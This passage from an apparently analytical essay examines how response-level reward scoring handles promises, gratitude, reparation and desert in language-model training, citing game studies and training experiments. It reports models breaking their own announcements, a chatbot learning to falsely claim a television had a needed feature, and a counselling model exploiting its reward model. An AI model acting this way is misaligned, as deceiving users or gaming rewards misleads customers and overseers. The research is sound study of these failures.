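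Other deviations are harmless. In another game, a player who volunteers gets nothing, and a player who doesn't gets $1 as long as somebody else volunteers. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 at nobody's expense. When the models could help themselves by deviating without hurting the group, they did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when they could deviate selfishly.

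Because the list covers every combination, it includes announcements that no sensible player would make, such as saying you will go to a bar that will be miserable because everyone else has said they are going too. So 56.6% isn't an estimate of how often a model would break a promise in real use. The announcements also aren't clearly promises in the full sense, because the model didn't choose to make them and the other players never accepted them. Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own, but models might treat their own words differently, as Vanberg's students did.

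The sequel, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, made an announcement, and then acted. In groups of a single model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in another. Each model's rate varied widely between games, so no single figure describes how trustworthy it is.

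A high rate of broken announcements doesn't always mean that someone suffers. In a game where five diners split the bill, Llama players broke 98.4% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Each averaged 2.99, almost the 3 that each player gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 players broke 96.7%, but by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2.00. A score based only on whether players did what they announced would be nearly the same for both.

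When the models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. A scorer who read both the plan and the announcement could therefore have marked down most of these announcements before the model acted. But Baldo and colleagues note that most reward models score only the final reply, not the reasoning before it. The written plans also may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. And in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's plans described only 4.5% of its breaches, so most of them would show up only when it acted.

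### What a scorer needs

A score for a single response can account for a backward-looking reason only if the scorer's input reflects any past facts that change what the response should be. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to help Ana or Ben this afternoon, and the right answer depends on whether the user promised to help Ana. If the scorer receives the same text either way, its scores must be wrong in one of the two cases, as a Markov reward is when the state leaves out the promise.

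A scorer can use a summary of the past instead of a full transcript. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models narrate 100 interactive stories while another model played a troublesome character. After every reply, an automatic auditor checked the reply against a list of plot rules and a ledger of established facts, then updated the ledger. If the narrator had said a door was locked, nobody could walk through it without an explanation. Even the best model got through 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of runs. These commitments are simpler than promises because nobody can release the narrator from a plot rule. But the narrator's earlier replies still limit what it may say next, and an auditor that judges one reply at a time can enforce those limits with the ledger.

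A reward model must also learn how the past matters. According to *MUSIC* (2025), widely used sets of preference data consist mostly of single questions with two answers, or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. Such data can contain promises, but the two responses in each comparison follow the same past. To teach a reward model that a promise matters, we could collect comparisons for pairs of conversations that are identical except that you promised Ana the afternoon in one of them. People should prefer the suggestion to help Ana if you made the promise, and to help Ben if you didn't.

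Adding up scores creates a separate problem, even if the scores rank the available replies correctly. We can add any number *c*(*x*) to the scores of all replies to input *x* without changing the reward model's predictions, because *c*(*x*) cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If suggesting Ana scores 4 after a promise and suggesting Ben scores 0, scores of 104 and 100 would fit people's choices equally well. The extra 100 makes no difference when we compare replies to the same input, because the group average also rises by 100.

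Now suppose that a trainer adds up scores over a conversation, and that the best suggestion scores 1 when there was no promise. A conversation with a promise earns 4 in its second half under the first set of numbers and 104 under the second. A model trained on the second set would have a very strong incentive to make promises to Ana. A real reward model probably wouldn't be this extreme, but people's comparisons don't rule it out, because they show which reply is better in a given situation, not whether it was good to get into that situation.

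The timing of the score also matters. Suppose a reassuring promise scores *m* points more than an honest "I may not manage it", and breaking the promise *t* turns later loses *b* points. With a discount factor of γ per turn, making and breaking the promise scores worse overall than the honest reply only if γ^*t* × *b* is greater than *m*. If *m* is 3 and γ is 1, any penalty above 3 is enough. But if training scores each reply separately, the later penalty doesn't affect the earlier reply's score. This amounts to setting γ to 0, so no penalty is large enough.

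Scoring responses one at a time can teach a model to keep promises made earlier in a conversation, if the scorer can see them. It can also discourage promises that the model has no way to keep. It can't discourage promises that the model could keep but won't, unless the model's plan shows that it won't.

### Gratitude, reparation and desert

These conditions apply to the other backward-looking reasons too, whether or not a program can owe anybody anything. An assistant can advise people who owe things to others, and we can ask whether scores for its advice would reflect those debts.

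Suppose Ana once gave up a day for you. Every week, your assistant suggests whom to help with a free afternoon, and your help would always give Ben 11 units of benefit and Ana 10. A scorer needs to know about Ana's kindness, and preferably her motive. Even then, the scorer can't object to suggesting Ben in any particular week, because you can still repay Ana later. After you follow these suggestions for 52 weeks, Ben has gained 572 units and you have done nothing for Ana. Spending one afternoon on her would have reduced the total benefit to 571.

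The fault is in the series as a whole, except perhaps when a single reply is the last one before it is too late. Baldo and colleagues describe a more trivial fault of this kind, in which a model begins most of its replies with "Okay", though any one such reply is harmless. When they trained the counselling model on its reward model alone, the share of these replies grew from almost none to about 60%. A scorer could reduce the problem by keeping a count, or by marking down the choice of Ben a little more each week, but that requires deciding how long gratitude can be put off.

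For reparation, the main danger is that the scorer can't see the original wrong. Suppose an assistant deleted Ana's notes yesterday by mistake, and today she starts a new conversation and asks for help rewriting them. If the scorer sees only today's conversation, a cheerful, useful reply will score well. A reply that begins by admitting the mistake may score worse, because the scorer will find the admission puzzling. If the scorer also has yesterday's log, the reply that admits the mistake should score higher. The scorer could tell from the log that the company running the assistant owes Ana something, but not how much.

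Desert is easier to score in one respect, because it doesn't matter who gives people what they deserve. The scorer needs a record of who dug the village ditch, but not of whom the assistant is acting for. However, fairness often involves a comparison. If an assistant marks Ana's and Ben's essays in separate conversations and gives both 70, each mark may be reasonable on its own, even though Ana's essay is clearly better. A scorer would have to read both replies to notice that Ana deserved a higher mark.

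### Scoring whole exchanges

An alternative is to score the whole exchange once it ends. The scorer can then see whether the system kept its promises and whether its replies form a pattern. *AgentLTL* (2026) does something like this for assistants that have to follow a procedure. Its reward depends on whether the full record of an assistant's actions complies with the rules, whether the answer is right, and how close the actions are to a model solution. During training, average compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770, and correct answers from 0.296 to 0.728. Because both improved, it is unlikely that the assistant had merely learned to satisfy the rules by doing nothing.

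Whole exchanges take longer to judge than single replies. *MUSIC* notes that comparing two long conversations, which may differ slightly in many places, is much more demanding than comparing two answers. Scoring a whole exchange also makes it harder to tell which reply earned the score. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts methods that calculate a separate advantage for each turn with methods that assign the same number to every turn in an exchange. If an assistant sends 20 replies and breaks a promise in one of them, the second kind of method penalises the other 19 equally. Good replies will also receive credit from exchanges that go well, but this takes more data.

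One score for the exchange also can't show whether the mistake was making the promise or breaking it. The assistant should not have promised a reminder if it had no scheduler, but if it had one, the mistake came later. A record of when the assistant made its promises, whether it could keep them, and what happened to each one would let a trainer penalize the right reply.

Some methods fall between scoring each response alone and giving every response the same score. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to improve programs for graphics processors over several attempts. Giving each attempt only its own score failed to reward weak early attempts that led to good later ones, and giving every attempt the best score in the series did not reflect what each had contributed. Adding later scores to each attempt's own, with a discount factor of 0.4 per turn, worked best. This suits a task where each attempt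 builds on the one before, but a promise may come due much later, and 0.4 discounts a penalty four turns away to about a fortieth of its size. In the example where the promise earned 3 extra points, the penalty for breaking it four turns later would have to exceed 117 points to outweigh them.

Even a whole conversation may not show whether an AI kept its promise. If a user asks tonight for a reminder tomorrow and the AI promises one, the conversation will probably end before the reminder is due. Scoring a reply tomorrow with a record of tonight's promise would be more informative than scoring all of tonight's conversation.

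### Whether the scoring is responsible

The three studies, by Tang, Wei and Shi and their colleagues, test finished models, so they show how the models behave but not that response-level scoring caused the behavior. The developers trained these models on many kinds of data and feedback, and none of the studies varied the training. A small model may act on a cancelled request because it loses track of the conversation, however its responses were scored. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models obey invalid cancellations out of a kind of deference, similar to some models' tendency to flatter users, but this is an interpretation.

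Changing the training gives more direct evidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of feedback. A language model played the customer. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to rely on what it told her. In one version she rated the chatbot right after the conversation, and in the other she rated it after a simulation showed her more about how her purchase would turn out.

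The researchers valued the customer's result at 0 if she bought nothing, at −1 if the product lacked a feature she needed, and otherwise at the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. Paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 therefore scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that a television had the resolution the customer wanted. With the later ratings, satisfaction and value both rose. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses had similar results.

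This supports the worry about grading a promise before anyone knows whether it was kept. A rater who has to guess how things will turn out rewards whatever makes her hopeful, and training then produces more of it. However, the chatbots were making claims about products, not promises, and a model simulated both the customers and the outcomes. The experiment also changed what the rater knew, not how much of the exchange she scored. It therefore suggests that the harm comes from missing information, and that scoring the same conversation later can avoid it.

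Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model on conversations of several turns, with a penalty for misleading the listener. They measured how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, since a seller can mislead a buyer about a house without saying anything false. Their model deceived 77.6% less than other models trained to follow instructions. But those models differed from theirs in more than how much of a conversation was scored at once, and the study didn't test promises.

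Training over more turns doesn't help if the reward model still misses what matters. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model on conversations with a simulated patient instead of single replies, and it still learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the gains from training over many turns come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better single steps. These gains can shrink or reverse when the agent has fewer turns.

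A direct test would train three copies of the same model, one on replies scored without the earlier conversation, one on replies scored with a ledger of promises, and one on whole exchanges scored together. Running each copy on Wei and colleagues' episodes could then show how often it keeps a promise that still binds it and drops one that doesn't.
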